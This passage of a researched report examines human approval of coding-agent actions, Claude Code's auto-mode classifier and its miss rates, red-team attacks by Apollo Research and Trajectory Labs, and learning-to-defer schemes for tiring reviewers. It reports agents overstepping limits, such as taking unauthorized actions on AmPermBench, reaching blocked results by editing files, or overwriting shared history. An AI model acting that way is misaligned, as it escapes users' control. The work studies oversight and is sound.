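Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, it is also unclear whether a minority of testers were consistently careful or everyone was careful occasionally. In the first case, a company could pick out its best reviewers, while in the second it would have to change the prompts or working conditions. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to show each tester several dangerous commands, spread over enough time that testers did not start to expect them.

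Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the choice of commands could have favoured a classifier it had designed to recognise such dangers. It also reports no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic's earlier tests suggest that auto mode doesn't block nearly that indiscriminately, but an independent team would need to repeat the experiment and include harmless commands in the score.

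People did better in an independent experiment with very different conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an AI agent's actions in email, shared documents and purchasing. Reviewing was their only task. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

With a conventional prompt, volunteers still approved 55% of the harmful requests. The prompt often lacked the information they needed. For example, it might show that the agent wanted to send a file to an approved auditor, but not that the file contained data the user had said to leave out. Hossain and colleagues also tried a display that repeated the user's original instructions and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps.

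| | Conventional prompt | Display of combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

The d′ calculated from these rates rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so people became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. People shown a plain log with the same facts as the best display approved 32.5% of harmful requests, and the difference between the log and the display was too uncertain to show that arranging the facts helped.

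Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would occupy a developer for 55 minutes a day. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions daily, so a design that works for 12 could overload them.

### The classifier's three tiers and two stages

Auto mode reduces the load by asking people about very little. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the system sorts actions into three tiers:

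1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the developer can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to the classifier.

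The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the input so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, but human reviewers usually see such explanations.

In the first stage, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reasons through the same evidence and can overrule the first. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped:

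| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but increases the number of misses. Even so, if 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of the classifier's blocks would be correct at these rates, and a person who was shown every block might learn to dismiss them.

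When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer way instead of asking the user, so a false alarm usually leads to just one more attempt. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to produce twenty mistaken blocks.

The 17% miss rate is less certain than the 0.4% figure. It is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. It also can't show whether the classifier does better than a careful person, because careful people had already stopped some of the actions.

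In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### A test with ambiguous instructions

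Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness directly in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks in running and maintaining software. In each task, the user's goal is clear, but the instructions leave open which items the agent may touch, how many, or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged whether each went beyond what the user had authorized.

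According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones. Another Claude model made the judgements, and people verified them.

Over a third of all actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Based on the published rates, these edits accounted for about 51 of the 115 misses. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often achieved the same result by editing a file. The classifier checked the other 64 or so and allowed them, a miss rate of 70.3% among the unauthorized actions it checked.

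Ji and colleagues point out that the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. The result also predates the changes Anthropic made before August. But a high catch rate on clearly dangerous commands, like those in the tester experiment, is weak evidence about cases where the danger depends on what the user meant.

Nobody tested people on AmPermBench, so they might do badly on it too. But the person who gave the instruction has the advantage of knowing what it meant. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted an agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous. A question such as "Do you want me to delete the shared copies as well?" uses that knowledge better than a request to approve a command.

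### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting records from a live database, meant a score of 7 or more. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

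These are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how often the monitoring flags harmless ones. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 caused serious harm, and the monitoring flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if auto sessions were longer and gave the monitoring more to flag.

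Users also choose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm than auto sessions, regardless of how well people review.

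The harmful actions in manual sessions may not have triggered a prompt. Many users have rules that allow almost any command without a prompt, and auto mode suspends those rules while manual mode keeps them. Part of the difference could therefore come from users never being asked, rather than from bad answers. Anthropic could separate the two causes by reporting how many of the harmful actions a person had approved at a prompt.

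Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about 13 coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups.

Automatic approval was therefore the more common factor, though Zhong and colleagues attribute it partly to the prompts, because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session. The frequency of either problem can't be estimated from their reports, because people post about disasters, not about the thousands of sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, and well-reviewed sessions leave few public traces.

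Of the cases where the outcome was known, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and asks the user in advance only about actions that can't be undone, such as reading a password. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using this system noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where a user could still reject them.

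This replaces many questions about what a command might do with one review of what it did. The final review can still fail. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving each step. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 or more, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

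One explanation is that experienced users had learned to watch the agent's work and step in when it went wrong, which would spare them the routine prompts while keeping some control. But Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledged in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that some users may have taken a while to find the setting to change this. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed all along from those who give up after ten.

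Interrupting an agent more often doesn't necessarily provide better protection. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Interrupting works well when a mistaken approach unfolds over several minutes, but a destructive command can finish before anyone reacts.

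Monitoring agents also takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents worked about six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Experts can also defer to an agent when they have only a few decisions to make. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent that argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip, at each of four points in an analysis. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These choices weren't errors, since both options were defensible, and some analysts may have found the arguments convincing. But only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their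 choices, which suggests that many did not recognise its influence. Reducing the number of queries would not address this kind of deference.

### Objections to automatic approval

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts Anthropic's main argument that constant permission prompts will not produce safe behaviour and that auto mode is better. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation, especially that it resists attackers who try to take control of an agent.

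Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test such attacks, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, though, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even in bypass mode, which runs without it.

A pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and kept others secret. After Anthropic improved auto mode, it caught about half of the secret attacks it had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Its miss rate on all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial and designed to find its weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

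Willison prefers to limit what an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision can't do much harm. This protects against mistakes by both people and the classifier, but Anthropic notes that such limits need upkeep, because each new capability requires configuration and some tasks need network access. Zhong and colleagues found in their reports that some users had switched restrictions off because they blocked legitimate work.

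Companies can also keep manual approval for a few kinds of action. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the old default, but an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers' accounts for publication, so they show how people can divide the work but not how well it goes. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

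Such reviews would be rarer than the old prompts and concern more important actions, which might make people more attentive. But testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing people fewer requests may not be enough. An experiment could compare developers who see every request with developers who see only the high-stakes ones, using the same planted commands and measuring false alarms in both groups.

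## Learning schemes in which a machine asks its operator

A coding agent that learns nothing from a developer's answers will keep asking questions at the same rate. Some researchers have designed systems that learn from each answer and so ask less over time. Several of these designs come with proofs that the system asks a limited number of questions or that its questions become rare. But the proofs assume that the reviewer, here called an operator or mentor, answers reliably however many questions there are.

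### Noticing an ambiguity

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem of inductive ambiguity identification. A system has to detect when its training examples fit several readings of a task, and ask the user which one they mean.

In a well-known parable, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learned to measure brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one. A better system would have noticed that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks under cloud and asked the user about one. A single answer would have shown whether the user cared about tanks or weather.

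Some ambiguities are not worth asking the operator about. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents plan from incomplete records and can question a human operator. It measures the value of each missing fact by the loss an agent risks by planning without it. This value depends on what else the agent knows, so one answer can make another question unnecessary.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

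Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a kind of learner, known as KWIK, that must either be accurate or admit ignorance. It starts with a set of hypotheses, and Li and colleagues assume that one of them is true. In each round, the learner receives an input and has two options:

- It can give an answer, which must be within a margin ε of the truth. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ.
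- It can say "I don't know" and then observe the answer. The total number of times it does this must stay below a bound that depends on ε, δ and the set of hypotheses.

The inputs can come in any order, even one an adversary has chosen, so the guarantee still holds when the learner's own actions affect what it encounters next.

This strictness can require many more questions. Suppose a learner must learn which of 40 features must all be present for the answer to be "yes". A learner that may guess can do this with at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong could need on the order of a million questions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a compromise by Sayedi and colleagues that allows the learner a fixed number of wrong predictions, which does not include wrong answers from the operator.

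The simplest KWIK method is enumeration. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If all the remaining hypotheses agree about a new input, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it asks the operator and discards the hypotheses that the reply contradicts. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so the number of questions is at most the number of hypotheses minus one.

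Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron always starts a fight unless a certain peacemaker is present. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner can therefore predict every fight after at most 379 questions, even though the patrons can form more than a million groups.

### Eight folders and seven questions

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete last year's version of a website, and any of eight folders might be the right one. The agent has eight candidate goals, one for each folder. It asks whether to delete each folder in turn. A "no" removes one candidate, and a "yes" removes all the others. The agent needs at most seven questions, because after seven noes only the eighth folder remains.

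Li and colleagues prove this bound only for answers without errors. A wrong answer removes the true goal, and the method never restores it. If the user means the eighth folder, the agent deletes the right one only if all seven answers are correct. The chance of this is about 70% if errors are independent and occur in 5% of answers, and about 21% if they occur in 20%. If the right folder is equally likely to be in any position, the agent often needs fewer answers, and the chance of deleting the right one rises to about 80% and 42%, respectively.

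The agent may not notice a user's mistake. If the user wants the third folder deleted but absent-mindedly says to keep it, and then answers the other questions correctly, the agent will delete the eighth folder without asking, because that is the only candidate left.

The same mistake happens if every answer is right but the user meant a ninth folder that the agent had not considered. KWIK learning rules this out by assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) calls this assumption one of the framework's main problems, since the real world is too complex for any learner's hypotheses to describe exactly. In both cases, asking the user to confirm the eighth folder would prevent the mistake if the user answered correctly. Enumeration omits this question because the remaining hypotheses no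 longer disagree.

An agent that can choose its questions could ask fewer. With eight folders, asking about one at a time can take seven questions, but asking "Is it one of these four?" rules out half the folders whatever the answer, so three such questions are enough. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a general version of this, in which each balanced question with m possible answers divides the probability of a wrong action by at least m. If 20% of answers are wrong, all three answers would be right 51% of the time, compared with 21% for all seven. But a question about four folders may be harder to answer than a question about one, which would raise the error rate.

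### Asking three times

An obvious fix is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. The table shows the effect of this when the user means the eighth folder.

| Error rate of each answer | All seven right, asking once | Error rate of the majority of three | All seven right, asking three times |
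|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 0.7% | 95% |
| 20% | 21% | 10.4% | 46% |
| 29% | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| 35% | 5% | 28% | 10% |

At a fixed error rate, voting always helps in this table. But it also triples the load, from 7 questions to 21, and the extra questions may make the operator less accurate. If the error rate rises from 20% to more than about 29%, voting does worse than asking once. An operator who starts at 5% needs voting less, but their error rate can rise by a larger factor, to about 13.5%, before voting stops helping.

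Voting also fails when most answers are wrong. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands. If three testers each erred independently at that rate, their majority vote would approve 95%.

More repetition gives more certainty, but the number of queries grows quickly. At a constant 20% error rate, the agent would have to ask each of the seven questions 13 times, for a total of 91 queries, to have a 95% chance of getting all seven right. Li and colleagues also use repetition to handle unreliable answers. Their method needs ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) observations to estimate the frequency of "yes" answers to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 185 observations.

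Their calculation treats each repetition as an independent trial, but a person's errors often have a shared cause. Suppose an operator is fresh half the time, with a 5% error rate, and tired the other half, with a 35% error rate, for an average of 20%. If the agent asks three times in quick succession, all three answers come from the same state, and the majority is wrong 14.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% if the errors were independent. Asking on different days, or asking different people, could recover some of the benefit. But if the operator has misunderstood what the folder contains, asking again may just produce the same wrong answer.

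### An agent that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, who then chooses the action. It works as follows:

1. The agent has a large set of models of how the world works. It gives each a probability and updates the probabilities with experience.
2. It selects the most probable models until together they cover more than a chosen share of the total probability, such as 95%.
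3. It judges each plan by the reward it expects in the worst of those models, and picks the plan with the best worst case.
4. Before acting, it randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, with likelier models drawn more often, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if its own estimate is zero, it defers.

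Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given catastrophe, even one its designers did not think to describe. This second result covers only events simple enough for the agent's models to represent.

The safety proof depends on a model that matches reality until the catastrophe happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience cannot rule this model out before the catastrophe happens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the model, any action that causes the catastrophe has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers.

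The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the safety guarantee doesn't cover actions the mentor chooses. Once a tired mentor has deleted a company's backups, the proof no longer shows that the agent will avoid doing the same. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a more recent mentor scheme with the same limit. It guarantees only that the agent's own policy won't trigger a covered event before a mentor does.

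The mentor's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the mathematics covers a mentor who gets worse. But the agent is then guaranteed only to match the mentor's worsened performance.

The proof also gives no limit on how many times the agent defers. If the probability of deferring at step t were 1/√t, for example, it would approach zero, but the agent would still defer about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealization because running it with a rich set of models would take too much computation.

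### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids those calculations by having the agent compare each situation with earlier ones. The agent tries to maximize the chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. It never observes how risky an action was, so it can learn only from what its mentor would do.

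There is a proof that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps querying its mentor at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

The positive result holds if what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows a policy it has learned from earlier answers. It asks for help when its proposed action is unlike anything the mentor has recommended in a similar situation, and occasionally at random. As the planned number of steps increases, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero.

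*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn a high reward where some changes are permanent. Over T steps, the number of questions grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, this bound is about 3% of a million steps if n is 1, but about 53% if n is 10. With ten dimensions, the bound would fall to 1% of steps only after about 10⁴⁴ steps.

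These figures come from an upper limit, so an agent might ask much less in practice. Plaut and colleagues expect that training data collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions. But they acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is.

In both papers, the mentor can be imperfect but does not get tired. The mentor's policy is fixed in advance and depends only on the current situation, so the mentor answers a question the same way however many times it is asked. If a real mentor gives a careless answer, the agent may copy it in similar situations without asking again, because those situations now count as familiar.

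*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated learners that relied on bad advice. Random mistakes by the expert slowed learning or made the advice useless, but advice that consistently pointed toward a false picture of the world could leave the learners worse off than no advice at all. An operator who approves everything errs only by approving what should be rejected, so the damage could resemble that of consistently misleading advice.

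### Questions per hour

A limit on the total number of questions in a run, such as a KWIK bound, doesn't limit how many arrive in an hour, even if every answer is perfect. The agent with eight folders could ask all seven of its questions within a minute, and the learner in the bar could ask hundreds in its first week. Questions are likely to cluster at the start, when the learner knows least.

A designer could cap the number of queries per hour, but an agent that has reached the cap must then wait or guess. Guessing gives up the accuracy guarantee, and waiting is fine for an agent handling old folders but not for one driving a car in traffic. Plaut (2025) notes in *Learning When Not to Learn* that relying on a capable mentor "can be costly or impractical at scale" and studies an agent that can decline to act instead of asking. This removes the reviewer's load, but if every situation is very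 unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn when acting would be worthwhile.

New tasks bring new ambiguities. Li and colleagues show that when a learner faces several separate kinds of input, the limits on questions for each kind add up. If a user gives an agent ten unrelated tasks a day, each with eight possible readings, the agent may ask up to seven questions per task, or 70 a day, and this daily load never falls. A user who changes their mind also creates new ambiguity, which KWIK learning does not allow for because it assumes the true goal is fixed.

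Running many copies of a system can multiply the number of questions people have to answer. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent for different customers, and each copy asks seven questions, a single support desk could receive 7,000 questions. Answering them at 30 seconds each would take about 58 hours. The questions could also arrive together if an update starts all the copies at once. If each customer answered their own agent instead, each would have seven questions to answer.

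If all 1,000 copies were working on the same task, they could share answers and would need only seven questions in total. But one wrong answer could then make every copy delete the wrong folder.

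## How often to ask a reviewer who tires

Mentor schemes generally treat the quality of the answers as independent of how many questions the machine asks. If people tire, each question also makes later answers slightly worse. A machine that took this effect into account would sometimes decide a case itself even when a person would judge that case better.

### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a model either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. Rejection learning, an older approach, passes the person any case where the model is unsure. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right, and gives the case to whichever is more likely to be right. If a fraud-detection model is 80% sure of its answer and an analyst gets similar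 cases right 90% of the time, the analyst should decide.

This rule treats each case separately, which works if the analyst's accuracy is fixed. But suppose that answering this case lowers the analyst's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on each of 60 later cases. Passing the case to the analyst then gains 0.10 correct decisions on average now but loses 0.12 later, so the model should decide the case. When the analyst tires, the best choice depends on how many cases the analyst has already answered and how many are still to come.

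### Coverage and catch rate

The trade-off is easiest to see in a system that ranks items by how suspicious they look and asks a person about the top k. Let s(k), the coverage, be the share of all harmful items that are among those k queries. Let r(k) be the reviewer's average catch rate on them at that load. The share of all harmful items that the system stops is then

s(k) × r(k)

Asking more raises the coverage but lowers the catch rate of a reviewer who tires. If the best k is somewhere between asking nothing and asking about everything, a tiny change in k leaves the product unchanged, so its derivative is zero:

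s′(k) × r(k) + s(k) × r′(k) = 0, or s′(k) / s(k) = −r′(k) / r(k)

In words, the proportional gain in coverage from one more query equals the proportional loss in catch rate. Here is an invented example in which 10 of 1,000 items are harmful:

| Queries | Coverage | Catch rate | Harmful items stopped | Share of queries that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 90% | 54% | 30% |
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 45% | 9% |
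| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Going from 20 queries to 100 multiplies coverage by 1.5, so it helps only if the catch rate stays above 60%, but the rate falls to 50%. Going to 1,000 queries adds little coverage, and the catch rate collapses. Asking 20 times is the best of these three options, though some other number might be better still.

Asking about everything is best if the catch rate at full load is at least as high as s(k) × r(k) for every smaller k. In the example, a reviewer who still caught 54% of harmful items after 1,000 queries would meet this condition. So would any reviewer whose catch rate didn't fall.

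A system that ranks items badly should also ask about more of them. If it picked items at random, 20 queries would contain only 2% of the harmful ones, and the same tiring reviewer would stop 1.8% of all harm. The reviewer would stop 5% with 100 queries and 10% with 1,000. Asking about all 1,000 items would then stop the most harm of the three, even though the reviewer would miss nine out of ten harmful items.

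r(k) can fall even without fatigue. As the system asks about less suspicious items, harmful ones become rarer among the queries, which also lowers a rational reviewer's catch rate. According to the threshold formula, a rested reviewer with a d′ of 2 and equal stakes would catch 72% of the harmful items they are shown at 20 queries, 44% at 100 and 10% at 1,000. The system would then stop 43%, 39% and 10% of all the harm, nearly the same pattern as in the table. Rest would not help this reviewer, but seeing the system's ranking might, because they could then be more suspicious of the top-ranked items.

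The order of the queries matters too. If the reviewer answers the 20 most suspicious items first, while fresh, later fatigue can't affect those answers, and further queries can only prevent more harm. A bank could sort a day's fraud alerts this way, but a coding agent can't sort its requests because they come up as the work goes on, and a dangerous one may follow a hundred routine ones.

### Limits on workload

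DeCCaF, a system that Alves and colleagues built at the company Feedzai, treats workload as a fixed limit. One model estimates how likely a bank-account application is to be fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly, using past cases that were each reviewed by only one analyst. A solver then distributes a batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, to minimize the expected cost of mistakes while giving each analyst a set number of cases.

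Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications based on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts. In one scenario, where rejecting a genuine customer cost about 6% as much as accepting a fraudster, the mistakes per 100 alerts under DeCCaF cost as much as accepting 3.4 fraudsters. The figure was 3.6 with an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.6 with the classifier alone. Across six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%, though in one of them it did no better than random assignment.

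This gain comes from choosing who reviews each case. It doesn't show how many cases people should review, because the experiment fixed that in advance by giving each analyst and the classifier about a tenth of the alerts. The simulated analysts' mistakes depended on the case, not the load, so an analyst with a limit of 200 cases was as accurate on the last case as on the first.

A more flexible approach is to ask less readily when the reviewer is busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can send questions to a queue of experts. The system sends a question if the expected loss from a wrong answer by the model exceeds the combined penalty for the review and the extra delay to later questions. As the queue grows, the system lets the model give less certain answers without review.

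The system can check the model's answers only against an expert's, so if it overestimated the model at the start, it might ask too rarely to correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use a pessimistic estimate of the model until it has enough evidence, which makes it ask more often at first. However, they assume that experts are always right, so a long queue delays answers but doesn't make them less accurate. The same calculation could include a decline in experts' accuracy as they tire, if someone knew how fast it happened.

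### A reviewer whose accuracy falls with each case

FALCON includes falling accuracy directly. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe a person who warms up over the first few cases, reaches a peak and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(c(n − m)))

In this formula, n is the number of cases the person has answered in the session, m is the value of n at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its floor, and c is the steepness of the decline. Cases that the AI handles cause no fatigue, and the person doesn't recover until the next session.

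Zhang and colleagues treat the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next one and the total must stay within a limit. At each step, their system, FALCON, uses the current case and the number the person has already answered to choose whether the person or the AI should answer. It earns a point if the answer is right. Over many simulated sessions, it learns which choices earn the most points while keeping the share of cases passed to the person within a range set by the designer.

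Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume a person's accuracy is fixed. The tests used four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, bone tissue from mice, and photographs labelled by emotion. They averaged accuracy over every division of the work, from the person deciding everything to the AI deciding everything. FALCON beat the best of the other methods by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the images.

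On the everyday objects, they also varied how quickly the simulated person tired:

| Simulated person's accuracy | Best method assuming fixed accuracy | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Declines gradually | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 images | 67.4% | 72.4% |

When the person hardly tired, dividing the work between the person and the AI had no advantage over leaving all of it to one of them. The AI was right only 65% of the time, so it was better to ask the person about every image.

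How useful FALCON would be in practice therefore depends on how fast real people tire, and its simulated people tire quickly. In the main test on everyday objects, half of the decline happened in the first 50 to 100 answers, and accuracy was falling toward a floor of 40% to 50%. By contrast, the English mammogram readers showed no significant change in catch rate over 200 women.

Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON with one measured fatigue curve, from a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale in which radiologists' catch rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did better than the other methods. But even in this test, the answers were simulated from the curve, and they were about colon tissue, not mammograms. The simulated people were equally accurate on easy and hard images, whereas real fatigue might mainly affect the hard ones.

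### A reviewer whose accuracy changes over time

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes fewer assumptions about how a person's accuracy changes. Its system hands a case to the person if they are at least as likely as the model to be right at that moment. One version learns a separate rule for each position in a sequence of cases. Another has a memory and receives feedback on whether the person's earlier answers were right.

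In this approach, accuracy depends on the time rather than on how many cases the person has answered. The system can avoid asking a tired reviewer, but it can't keep the reviewer fresh by asking less. The approach addresses a different problem from FALCON, and would suit a radiologist who tires over the day whatever the software does.

Mou and colleagues compared their system with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time:

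- **Everyday images.** Simulated people followed the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers. The combined accuracy of person and model rose by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers, the version with a memory gained 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest of these gains could be due to chance.
- **Chest X-rays.** The simulated radiologist's accuracy rose and fell over a working week. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the system's score rose from 0.79 to 0.84 with one pattern and from 0.77 to 0.81 with another.
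- **Hate speech.** With invented curves, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

The three crowd workers are the best evidence because their decline was real, but they were unusual. Mou and colleagues chose them from the only 18 of 2,571 workers who lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a 200-image session. One of the three had failed four of ten attention checks, so this worker may have stopped trying.

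The pattern for the chest X-rays came from a study of how closely trainee radiologists' draft reports matched the final versions at different times of the week. When Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to a realistic range of accuracy, the changes in accuracy were too small to affect which cases the system should pass on. They therefore exaggerated the changes as what they call a stress test. The original pattern suggests that, for those trainees at least, a system that tracked fatigue would have made almost the same decisions as one that ignored it.

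The mix of cases may matter more than their number, at least in short sessions. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), Pesenti, Teso and colleagues asked 226 people to each classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Accuracy did not change significantly from one block of 50 pictures to the next. But people correctly classified only 62% of the smooth galaxies when 90% of their pictures were smooth, compared with 72% when half were and 79% when 10% were.

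This is the opposite of what happens when targets are rare in baggage searches. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a fairly even mix, so they begin to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. Participants received no feedback that could have corrected this expectation. If reviewers of an AI system behaved the same way, a flood of harmless queries would make them raise more false alarms and possibly increase their catch rate. A designer therefore can't assume even the direction of the change.

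### Turan's simulation of agent approvals

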